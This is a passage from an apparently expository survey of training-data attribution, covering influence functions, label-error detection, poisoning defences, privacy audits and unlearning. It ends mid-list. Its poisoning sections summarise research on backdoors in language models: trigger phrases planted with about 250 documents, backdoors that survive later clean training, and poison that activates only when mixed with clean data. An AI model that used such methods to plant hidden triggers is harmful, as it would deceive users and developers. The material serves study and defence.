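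The GPT-2 results are consistent with this account. Each time Li and colleagues quadrupled the number of dimensions in LoGRA, its linear datamodeling score rose, from 0.137 to 0.214 and then to 0.312. But the theorems do not cover networks like GPT-2, because they assume fewer parameters than training examples and a Hessian that is well-behaved near the fitted parameters, which rules out the flat directions that make neural networks difficult.

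### Whether high scores identify the relevant examples

An influence method can predict changes in loss without identifying the examples that taught a model a particular skill or fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) look for such examples by removing every training sentence with a chosen property and retraining. For example, they remove sentences with reflexive pronouns and check whether the new model still prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". If the original model prefers the correct sentence and the retrained one does not, the removed sentences probably taught the distinction. The researchers then check whether influence methods give those sentences high scores.

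They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and examined four grammatical patterns and facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. In their general corpus, only 601 of 7,731 pairs of related entities appeared together more than ten times. This was too little evidence for most of the facts, so they trained a separate model on Wikipedia.

On average, the highest-scoring examples were relevant to the model's output, but they did not always contain the property under test. How often they did varied with the property, model size and attribution method. A sentence could score highly for the reflexive example because it concerns boys or injuries, even if it contains no reflexive pronoun. One way to reduce this problem is to score each training sentence for both the correct and the incorrect version and take the difference, since the two versions differ only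 in the grammatical point.

The retraining here removed whole sets of sentences, so it cannot show that any one of them was necessary. The two models were also trained on their data in different orders, so whether a particular distinction seemed to depend on the removed sentences may be partly due to chance.

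## Mislabelled and planted training examples

Changing a training example can move the fitted model much further than deleting it. Suppose ten people each label a copy of the same photograph of a dog. Nine write "dog" and one writes "cat". If nothing else in the data affects this prediction, a logistic regression without regularisation gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. Deleting one "dog" record lowers the probability to 8/9, or about 0.889. Changing that record's label to "cat" lowers it to 0.8, a drop nine times as large.

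Deleting a training example removes its gradient gᵢ, while altering it also adds a new gradient g̃ᵢ. Koh and Liang estimate the refitted parameters after an alteration as θ̂ + H⁻¹(gᵢ − g̃ᵢ). If a record is labelled "dog" and the model already predicts "dog", its gradient is small and deleting it changes the fit little. Relabelling the record "cat" gives it a large gradient in the opposite direction.

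### Why a wrong label stands out

An example's self-influence is the estimated rise in its own loss when it is left out of training, gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ. For the ten photographs, the size of each gradient is the gap between the predicted probability and the label, which is 0.1 for a "dog" record and 0.9 for the "cat" record. The summed loss has curvature 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9. Squaring the gradients and dividing by the curvature gives a self-influence of 0.011 for each "dog" record and 0.9 for the "cat" record, 81 times as much. The other nine records all push the prediction towards "dog", so only the "cat" record holds its own loss down. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a model in which an example has high self-influence as bending excessively to accommodate that example.

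A developer can therefore rank the training examples by self-influence and ask people to check the labels at the top. Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 emails after flipping 10% of the "spam" and "not spam" labels at random. Checking emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels sooner than starting with the highest training loss, and much sooner than going in random order. Ranking by training loss can miss an error with high leverage, such as the point (10,0) in the five-point regression.

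Self-influence measures how much an example disagrees with the rest of the data, not whether its label is wrong. If nine out of ten people wrongly labelled the same example "cat", the one correct label would have the highest score. A search for high scores can therefore miss mistakes that many annotators share. Correct labels on rare types of example also get high scores, since few other examples support them.

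### How well the search works

In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) ranked training images by how much each raised the loss on misclassified test images. They trained a network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s. At one threshold, this ranking flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones, or roughly 1,070 real errors and 40 false alarms among about 11,800 training images.

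The same method worked much less well on chest X-rays, after the researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for one condition to negative. Mislabelled images still tended to score higher than correctly labelled ones, but the scores of the two groups overlapped more. For one misclassified scan, only three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. The researchers suggest that the network may not have learned the X-rays well, and that computing the Hessian for only its last layer may have made the scores less reliable.

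The choice of method matters even on simple images. Panda and colleagues tested how well different methods recovered labelling errors when 20% of handwritten digits were mislabelled. Their method, which accounts for randomness in training, beat TRAK by about 14% and the standard influence function by about 4%, but did no better than TracIn, an older method that compares gradients from different stages of training.

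Researchers usually create label errors at random, whereas people mislabel ambiguous images. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) used CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labelled by human annotators, in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*. They measured the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. Once the network had converged on the noisy labels, three common methods scored between 0.54 and 0.66.

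Ye and colleagues raised this figure to about 0.96 by first tuning the network on separate examples with clean labels. Their score has the same form as self-influence, gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, but they take the gradient from the retuned network and the Hessian from the clean examples. They attribute the earlier failures to sharp curvature in the loss on those examples. The improvement depends on a set of labels the developer can trust.

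A method can also find some errors very reliably but miss most of them. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, studied the effective rank of the training gradients, roughly the number of directions they spread over. If the gradients' variation is split evenly between two directions, the effective rank is 2, and if 99% of it lies in one, the effective rank is about 1.06. Wrong labels push the network in unusual directions, so the effective rank rises while the network is memorising them and falls afterwards. The researchers took the gradients from when the effective rank was at its peak and measured how much it dropped when they left out one example's gradient, without retraining.

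On CIFAR-10N, 39.7% of the images that Bathula and Joshi examined had wrong labels, compared with 94.4% of the 100 largest contributors. Wrong labels were therefore about 2.4 times as common among the largest contributors as in the whole sample, close to the maximum possible ratio of 2.5. But those 100 images included only about 12% of the roughly 810 wrong labels in the sample, and over the whole ranking the method scored just 0.61 on the measure that Ye and colleagues used. Bathula and Joshi say that the method is not meant as a general detector of label errors, and that ranking by loss or confidence can work better in some settings.

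### Rewriting influential examples

The difference between deleting and altering an example also appears in language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. They then retrained each model, with the data in the same order, after deleting those examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses.

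Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the responses so that they declined to answer made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to give answers had the reverse effect. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples. An influence score can therefore identify examples worth rewriting even when it poorly predicts the effect of deleting them.

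An attacker can exploit the same leverage. In 2017, Koh and Liang retrained only the last layer of an image classifier on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. They could reverse its prediction on 335 of the 591 test images it had classified correctly by making a change to one training image that a person wouldn't notice. Each attack was designed for a single test image, and they expected such attacks to become harder with more training data.

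### The number of poisoned documents

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering training examples to change a model's behaviour. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary test questions do not contain the trigger, so the model's test results barely change.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes unrealistic for large models. For example, an attacker would have to control 260 million tokens to poison 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the model and its dataset (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a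 Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also halved and doubled the amount of text for the two smallest sizes.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset to make models produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained every combination with three seeds, making 72 models. Attacks with 100 documents failed, but 250 documents were enough at every model size. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

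Linear regression suggests why extra clean data might not help against a planted trigger. Suppose one input column is 1 in the k poisoned records, where the trigger is present, and 0 in all the others. Clean records provide no information about that column's coefficient, however many there are. If they have already fixed the other coefficients, and a squared penalty of total strength c pulls this one towards zero, it reaches k/(k + c) of the value it would have without the penalty. That fraction depends on the number of poisoned records but not on the total number of records. By contrast, when a photograph is mislabelled, correct labels on the same photograph directly counteract the wrong one.

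A backdoor can require more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a different behaviour in a model with 4 billion parameters. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Near that threshold, whether the backdoor formed depended on the random seed, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a set of examples is harmless.

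Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since shown that backdoors can survive later training on clean data. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the attacks were more successful in the larger ones.

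### When clean data strengthens poisoned data

Poisoned data can even depend on clean data to work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on lists of numbers meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. The lists contained no German. The attack relied on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait of the model that wrote its training data. The researchers also trained an image classifier to read digits, with a small white patch as the trigger for the answer "7", and tested it on kinds of digit that had never carried the patch in training.

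| Training data | Planted behaviour when the trigger is present |
|---|---|
| Language model, 5,000 poisoned examples | 0% |
| The same, plus 100,000 clean examples of the same task | 72.0% |
| Image classifier, 500 poisoned examples | 9.8% |
| The same, plus 9,000 clean images of the same digits | 60.5% |
| The same, plus 9,000 clean images of other digits | 6.2% |

Training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture was trained for still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the language result. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the model can associate the planted behaviour with either, and regularisation favours the task. The behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, because the task is absent. Clean examples show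 the task without the behaviour, which makes the trigger the better explanation.

This result rules out any method that gives each example a fixed score and adds them up. Neither the poisoned examples nor the clean examples had any effect alone, so each group's scores would have to sum to zero. The predicted effect of the mixture would then also be zero, but the actual figure was 72%. A more accurate Hessian would not help, because no set of fixed scores can fit all three results.

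Clarke and colleagues illustrate the interaction with a ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared penalty. With p poisoned examples and m clean examples of the same task, the model shows this fraction of the planted behaviour:

L = 1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + m)]

Here a and c measure how strongly the penalty discourages associating the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76. Deleting one clean example lowers L by about 0.00000009. Multiplying that by 100,000 gives a predicted fall of 0.009 for deleting all of them, but the actual fall is 0.73, about 84 times as much. Deleting one clean example has so little effect because the others provide the same contrast.

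Random subsets could also hide the problem. A random half of the mixture would contain about 2,500 poisoned and 50,000 clean examples, which gives L = 0.61. Nearly every random half would have a similar value, so a test like the linear datamodeling score would rarely include the subsets where the behaviour disappears.

Adding unrelated instruction data produced no German, and the effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples however much clean data the researchers added. One model learned the behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data, which the regression formula does not explain. The language experiments used two small models, but they show that a developer can test a batch of data alone, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing it with harmless data.

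### Voting over disjoint data

A developer who cannot identify the poisoned examples can still limit how many predictions they change. The Huber loss and averaging over random subsets both reduce the effect of individual examples, but Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a guarantee for a specific prediction. Their method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one part of the data, using only that example's content.
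2. The developer trains a separate model on each part, with a fixed seed.
3. The models vote on each new input.

Suppose 101 models vote 70 to 31 for "dog" over "cat". Altering the examples in one part can change only one model's vote. If an attacker alters 19 parts and switches 19 votes from "dog" to "cat", "dog" still wins by 51 to 50. With 20 parts, "cat" could win by 51 to 50. Changes to any 19 parts therefore cannot change the result, however many examples are altered within them. In general, the number of parts for which this guarantee holds is half the winner's lead, rounded down, or one fewer if the lead is even and ties go to the runner-up. The argument does not require convexity or a Hessian, so it applies to neural networks.

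The number of examples the guarantee covers depends on the rule that assigns examples to parts in the first step. Adding or deleting an example affects one part, so the 70-to-31 vote survives any 19 additions or deletions. Altering an example may move it from one part to another and so affect both, which reduces the guarantee to nine altered examples. If an attacker can change only labels and the rule ignores labels, the guarantee covers 19 altered examples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends this approach to networks of connected records by counting how many parts one altered object can affect.

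### What the guarantee costs and leaves unprotected

Accuracy falls mainly because each model learns from a small fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images of handwritten digits against more than 500 added images. This requires a lead of more than 1,000 votes, and therefore more than 1,000 models, so each model is trained on fewer than 60 of the 60,000 training images on average. That can be enough for simple digits, but on the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, the guarantee for at least half of the test images covered only nine added images. Accuracy falls most on rare cases, because if a type appears once in the training data, only one of the 101 models can memorise it, and the other 100 can outvote that model.

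Training 101 models on separate parts of the data need not take much more computation than training one model on all of it, if computation is proportional to the amount of data. But the developer must store all 101 models and run them all for every prediction. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models, which requires more training. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, if its conjecture is true and the models need as little data as possible to learn.

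The basic guarantee is often pessimistic because it assumes that one altered example is enough to change a model's vote. If each model needed three label changes to switch, overturning the 70-to-31 vote would take at least 60. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates exactly how many label changes each model needs, for idealised, infinitely wide networks. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts and using these counts gave a median guarantee up to 26.5% larger than using 1,000 parts without them. This result covers changed labels, not added or altered images.

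A certified prediction can still be wrong, because an error that annotators make throughout the data can mislead most of the models at once. Inputs with close votes have little or no protection, and even a 70-to-31 vote gives no guarantee against 250 planted documents spread across the parts. The guarantee also requires that poisoned data not influence the models by any other route. If the models all start from the same pretrained network, for example, the vote offers no protection against a backdoor already in that network.

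The guarantee covers changes to the training data, not to the input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it applies to backdoors only if the trigger would have no effect on models trained without the poisoned examples. If models trained on clean data misclassify an altered input, the vote will too.

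## Auditing for dependence on a single record

Voting over disjoint data limits the effect of single records by design. Most trained models have no such guarantee, so an auditor has to find out how much they depend on a record by comparing the results of training with and without it. Auditors do this to check that a training procedure is stable, to measure how much a model reveals about the people in its data, and to confirm that a developer has removed someone's record from a model.

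### Testing a training procedure from outside

Many training procedures are too complicated for anyone to prove that they are stable. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, consider an auditor who can run such a procedure on any dataset and look at the resulting predictions, but who knows nothing about how it works. They count a procedure as stable, for a tolerance t and a failure rate q, if

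P( |f̂ₙ(x) − f̂ₙ₋₁(x)| > t ) ≤ q

Kim and Barber call a training algorithm stable if the predictions f̂ₙ(x) and f̂ₙ₋₁(x) differ by more than t with probability at most q. Here f̂ₙ is a model fitted to n random examples, f̂ₙ₋₁ is the model fitted with the same seed after dropping the last example, and x is a fresh input. For a model that predicts house prices, t might be $1,000 and q might be 10%. This definition concerns random datasets from one distribution, which a statistical test can sample, whereas uniform stability covers every possible dataset, so no finite sample could confirm it.

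Their test has four steps:

1. Split the available data into disjoint sets, each with n labelled examples and one extra input.
2. On each set, fit the model to all n examples, then fit it again without the last one.
3. Count the sets on which the two predictions for the extra input differ by more than t.
4. Compare that count with the count that a failure rate of q would produce.

Because the datasets share no data, their results are independent. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 5.2% with 28 datasets (0.9²⁸) and 4.7% with 29 (0.9²⁹). An auditor therefore needs 29 disjoint datasets of size n, with no failures, to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 10% of cases are unstable. If one failure occurs, the auditor needs 46 datasets. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 299 datasets with no failures. For a procedure that trains on 10,000 examples, even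 the 10% limit requires 290,000 labelled examples and 58 fits.

A procedure that meets the standard can easily fail the test. If its true failure rate is 5%, it has a 23% chance of completing 29 datasets without a failure, and if the true rate is 1%, the chance is 75%.

### A limit on every black-box test

Using each example in only one dataset looks wasteful. An auditor could instead draw thousands of overlapping datasets from the same examples, or simulate new ones. Kim and Barber prove that none of this helps much. Let α be the allowed chance of certifying an unstable procedure, q* the true failure rate, and κ the number of disjoint datasets that the data could supply. The chance that a valid test certifies a stable procedure is then at most

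α · [ (1 − q*) / (1 − q) ]^κ

The simple test reaches this limit when it has too few datasets to allow a failure, provided that it decides borderline cases at random so that its error rate is exactly α.

If an auditor wants to check stability at the sample size they actually have, κ = 1. With α = 5% and q = 10%, the formula then implies that they can certify even a perfectly stable procedure at most 5.6% of the time, hardly more often than an unstable one.

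The proof alters a stable procedure so that it returns a corrupted model whenever its n training examples include one particular value. It also alters the data source slightly, so that just over 10% of datasets of size n contain this value. The altered procedure is now unstable, but an auditor with n examples has a nearly 90% chance of never seeing the value. Resampling the same examples cannot produce it, and simulated data are extremely unlikely to include that exact number. When the value is absent, the auditor sees exactly what the original procedure would have shown, and so certifies the altered procedure at least about 0.9 times as often as the original. Since a valid test certifies the altered one at most 5% of the time, it can certify the original at most 5%/0.9 of the time.

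This argument needs data with infinitely many possible values. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extend it to data with finitely many possible values and to auditors with limited computation. Let B be the total number of training examples that the auditor can feed to the procedure over all runs, counting repeats. Even with unlimited data, the chance of certification follows the same formula with B/n in place of κ, because the procedure could be unstable on a few seeds that the auditor never tries. With enough computation for ten full-sized fits, an auditor can certify a perfectly stable procedure at most 14% of the time.

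If each record can take only finitely many values, an auditor could in principle make up for a small sample by trying them all. This may be feasible for ten yes-or-no columns, which allow only 1,024 inputs, but not for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, which allow about 10²³⁶. Luo and Barber conclude that when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only way to certify stability without assumptions.

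Stability can be proved without a test if the procedure is known to minimise a convex loss with a squared penalty, or to average models fitted to random subsets of the data. Kim and Barber find that it helps little to know only that the fitted models are simple, for instance that they are all linear, because the procedure can still be unstable in how it chooses among them, and a test can miss this.

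### Privacy as a limit on telling datasets apart

A stable procedure can still expose individuals. The stability test uses a fresh input, so it can miss an effect that appears only at the deleted record. For example, the nearest-neighbour classifier is stable in this sense, but anyone who queries it at a training record's exact location learns that record's label.

Differential privacy rules this out by limiting how well anyone could tell neighbouring datasets apart from the trained model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, state the standard definition. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set E of possible outcomes,

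P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ E) + δ

The second parameter, δ, is usually tiny and allows for rare exceptions. If both parameters are zero, the two datasets give identical distributions of models. If δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely.

Ordinary ERM does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε when δ = 0. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is always 22, but removing the 100 changes it to 2.5, so the probability of getting 22 falls from one to zero. Private training therefore has to add randomness. At each step, the most common method, DP-SGD, scales down any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients.

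Private training can still come close to minimising the training risk. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *Learning with Differential Privacy*, prove that a problem is learnable with privacy if and only if some private procedure's training risk approaches the minimum as the number of training examples grows. Without the privacy requirement, approaching the minimum does not guarantee learning, because the procedure may be unstable, whereas a private procedure is necessarily stable.

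### From a membership test to a privacy parameter

Membership inference is a test for whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A simple version flags the record as a member if the model's loss on it is unusually low. Its true positive rate is the share of members that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. If E is the set of models on which the test flags a given record, the definition of differential privacy gives

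true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

When δ is negligible, a test that flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members implies that e^ε is at least 10, so ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. If half the records are members, this test is right only 54.5% of the time, but a record it flags is ten times as likely to be a member as a non-member. Average accuracy can therefore be close to chance even when there is a serious leak for a few people.

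The true rates are unknown, so an auditor has to allow for sampling error. *SnapAudit* (2025) uses a lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and an upper one for the false positive rate. The table applies this approach to the same observed rates of 10% and 1%, with 95% confidence overall and independent trials.

| Members and non-members tested | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Lower bound on ε |
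|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 of each | 100 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 of each | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.2 |

An audit of this kind can only give a lower bound on ε, while a proof gives an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the software contains an error. If the audit's bound is low, the procedure may be private or the test may be weak.

### Audits that need one training run

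The classic audit trains a model hundreds of times on each of two datasets that differ in one record, then looks for differences between the resulting models. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), the audit's lower bound on the privacy parameter approaches the true value, given a suitable pair of datasets and enough runs. But few developers would train a large model hundreds of times for an audit.

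Steinke and colleagues reduced the number of runs to one by testing many records at once. The auditor chooses a set of records, often invented ones called canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which records were included and may abstain when unsure. If δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 50% for ε = 0 and 91% for ε = 2.3. An auditor who gets 900 of 1,000 guesses right can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 2.0.

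All the canaries influence the same model, so the guesses aren't independent, and earlier researchers who pooled the guesses had no proof that this was valid. Steinke and colleagues proved that m coin tosses in one run are essentially as informative as m separate runs, as long as δ is small. They tested an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 using DP-SGD, with a proven limit of ε ≤ 4. With access to the model's weights throughout training, they established that ε was at least 1.8.

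The gap between 1.8 and 4 could mean that the proof overstates the leakage or that the audit understates it. One-run audits seem to underestimate the true parameter for some procedures, no matter how many canaries they use. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets tighter bounds by using the roughly normal distribution of the canaries' scores instead of converting the scores to yes-or-no guesses.

An audit can also substantially understate what a model reveals if it uses ordinary canaries, such as the random or mislabelled images in earlier audits. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) searched for images that would be as easy as possible to detect. With one auditing procedure, these images gave lower bounds several times higher than the ordinary canaries did, although the advantage was less consistent under the strictest privacy settings.

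### Detecting single records in language models

The strongest membership tests compare a model with many others, some trained on the record and some not. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test how well this works. For each attack, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a pool of web text. They then checked whether the target model's loss on a text more closely resembled the losses of reference models trained on that text or of those that weren't.

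The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. For models trained typically, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens per parameter, the score never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repetition made records much easier to detect. The score for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through the same data.

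Results for individual texts were unreliable. Half the texts in the pool were members, and of the 1,000 that the attack rated most likely to be members, 713 were. For many other texts, the prediction could change with the random seed. Detecting a text also did not mean that the model was likely to reproduce it. When the researchers tried to extract the 713 texts, even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

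Fine-tuning on a smaller, private dataset carries more risk. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron. They generated 6,000 canary emails with a language model, using a setting that makes unlikely words more common, then added 3,000 of them to the training data and held back the rest. These canaries were easier to detect than random tokens, real emails or templates filled with fake personal details. They also revealed leakage in some privately trained models where every other type of canary gave weak results.

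The researchers then had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 synthetic emails, as a company might if it wanted to share realistic data without releasing the model. They trained a second model on these emails and tested it for the original canaries. The second model still gave the canaries higher probabilities than the held-out emails, and it could complete some of them. Releasing only the synthetic emails was therefore not safe, although it leaked much less than releasing the model.

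For their main results, they inserted each canary ten times, so those results measure the effect of ten identical records. The copies made up 6.4% of the training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that low measured leakage is necessary for privacy but often not sufficient.

### Auditing a model that already exists

An outside auditor usually cannot insert canaries, because training is already over. The auditor can instead compare texts known to be in the training data with texts known not to be, but the two sets may also differ in other ways. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of books published before 2020 and books published after 2023. A classifier could separate them by topic and vocabulary even if the model had trained on neither, and an auditor who overlooked this would report a privacy leak.

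Their correction first estimates how easily someone could identify each text as a member from the text alone. It then randomly discards some of the auditor's correct guesses, discarding more when the text alone makes membership easier to identify. They tested it on GPT-2 small during fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, using text from another model as non-members. They report leakage as a parameter μ. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if distinguishing neighbouring datasets is at least as hard as distinguishing two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart.

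| Passes through the data | Corrected lower bound on μ | Result without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.17 to 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 75 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 1.40 |
| 150 | 0.67 to 0.76 | 1.86 |

The ranges come from six ways of estimating the differences between the texts. At μ = 0.67, the best possible test is right about 63% of the time when half the records are members, compared with 82% at μ = 1.86. The uncorrected figures are not valid bounds. The corrected ones rely on the estimates capturing every relevant difference, which an auditor can sometimes disprove but never prove. If the two groups barely overlap, the method gives no useful answer. When Cebere and colleagues compared the Enron emails with a collection of spam, a classifier could separate them almost perfectly and the corrected bound fell to zero.

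Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* by using random strings that already occur in training data, such as the hashes that programmers use to label versions of files. An auditor who finds a hash in a dataset can generate as many others in the same format as needed. Each of these was as likely as the real one to appear in the data, so a model that assigns the real one a higher probability must have learned it.

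Using more candidates also makes privacy audits more powerful. If an auditor has to pick the real string out of c candidates, the chance of success is at most e^ε/(c − 1 + e^ε) when δ = 0. Rossi and colleagues used 197 strings to audit models they had fine-tuned with DP-SGD. With two candidates per string, even 197 correct answers would establish only that ε is at least 4.2. With 32 candidates, the same result would establish that ε is at least 7.6. Using more candidates helps mainly when privacy is weak, because if the model is strongly private, it is nearly impossible to pick the real string out of many candidates.

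On Pythia, an openly documented language model with 12 billion parameters, the best single test ranked real strings above generated ones about 60% of the time on average. The figure was 72% for strings from the code-sharing site GitHub and about 50% for those from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. When the researchers pooled 100 strings and used a p-value threshold of 0.01, they correctly identified every dataset that the models had trained on, with no false positives among the few they had not. An auditor may therefore be able to show that a developer used a large collection, even when the evidence about any one record in it is weak.

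### Removing a record from a trained model

In some circumstances, the EU's data protection law lets people demand that a company erase their data. Deleting a person's record from a database does not change a model already trained on that record. Unlearning means changing the model to match one refitted without the record. Because training is usually random, the two should match in distribution across seeds.

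Refitting from scratch meets this standard by definition but can take a lot of computation. A developer who has trained 101 voting models on separate parts of the data can reduce the computation by retraining only the model whose part contained the record. For a single convex model, a Newton step with random noise to hide its error takes even less computation. In 2020 Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed certified removal, a formal standard for this approach. It resembles differential privacy, but it compares the model after removal with one refitted without the record.

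Suppose the Newton step provably lands within a distance E of the refitted parameters, and the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. Telling the result from a refitted model with the same noise is then as hard as telling which of two bell curves a sample came from when their centres are E/σ standard deviations apart. If σ is ten times E, the best possible guess is right about 52% of the time.

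How much the noise damages the model depends on which theorem bounds the error E. For the logistic regression with a million examples and 100 parameters, the older bound of about 100 would require a σ of about 1,000, which would make the model useless. At the error rate that Rubinstein and Hopkins prove for Gaussian inputs, E is about 10⁻¹⁰ and σ about 10⁻⁹, which would have no visible effect. Both figures ignore constants. Hiding the record's whole effect without a removal step would require far more noise than this, with σ at about 10⁻⁴, because one example typically moves these parameters by about 10⁻⁵.

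Removing a record does not protect it from someone who kept a copy of the old model. The two models differ by about 10⁻⁵, far more than the noise of 10⁻⁹, and the direction of the difference depends on the deleted record.

### Why checking deletion in large networks is disputed

No comparable theorem covers large neural networks, because their losses are not convex. A developer might run a few training steps that raise the loss on the unwanted record and then report that the model has forgotten it. Comparing the model with networks retrained without the record, with many random seeds, would test this claim directly, but would require the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

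Many developers check deletions with a membership inference test and count a deletion as successful if the test does not flag the record afterwards. On a typical pretrained language model, Hayes and colleagues' membership inference attack often failed to identify records that were in the training data, so a deletion procedure that did nothing would often pass.

The test can also favour the wrong result. If a quotation appears in hundreds of other documents, a model refitted without one of them will still predict it well. Suppose the refitted model gives the quotation's last word a probability of 0.8 and the supposedly unlearned model gives it 0.1. The second model is far from the refitted model it should match, even though it scores better on the test, and its unusually low probability could reveal which text someone asked to delete.

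A developer who plans ahead can run a better test by adapting the one-run privacy audit. The developer decides by coin toss whether to include each of 1,000 canaries, trains the model, deletes the included canaries and asks an auditor to guess which ones had been included. If deletion were perfect, the auditor would guess right about 500 times. If the auditor guessed right 527 or more times, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that some trace remained. A result near 500 would be weaker evidence that none did, since a better attack might succeed, and real records may be harder to remove than invented ones.

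Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could prove from the finished model that a record was deleted. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2, and so do 1 and 3 alone, so the fitted mean does not show whether the data included the 2. In 2022 Thudi, Jia and colleagues argued that neural networks have the same problem, because training on different batches of data can produce almost the same parameters. They think an auditor has to examine how the developer carried out the deletion. Baluta and colleagues replied in 2023 with conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same update, and these conditions held at every checkpoint they tested. The disagreement is partly about whether nearly equal parameters should count as equal. Checking either claim requires the developer's saved checkpoints and training batches, which someone who can only query the released model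 does not have.

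## Tracing a trained model's behaviour to its training examples

An auditor can start with something a model did, such as writing a hateful speech on request, and look for the training examples that made it more likely. Influence functions can rank candidate examples, but only further training can show whether those examples mattered. Privacy and deletion audits work in the opposite direction, starting with a known record and looking for its effect on a model.

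### From a behaviour to a ranked list

An influence-function audit has six steps:

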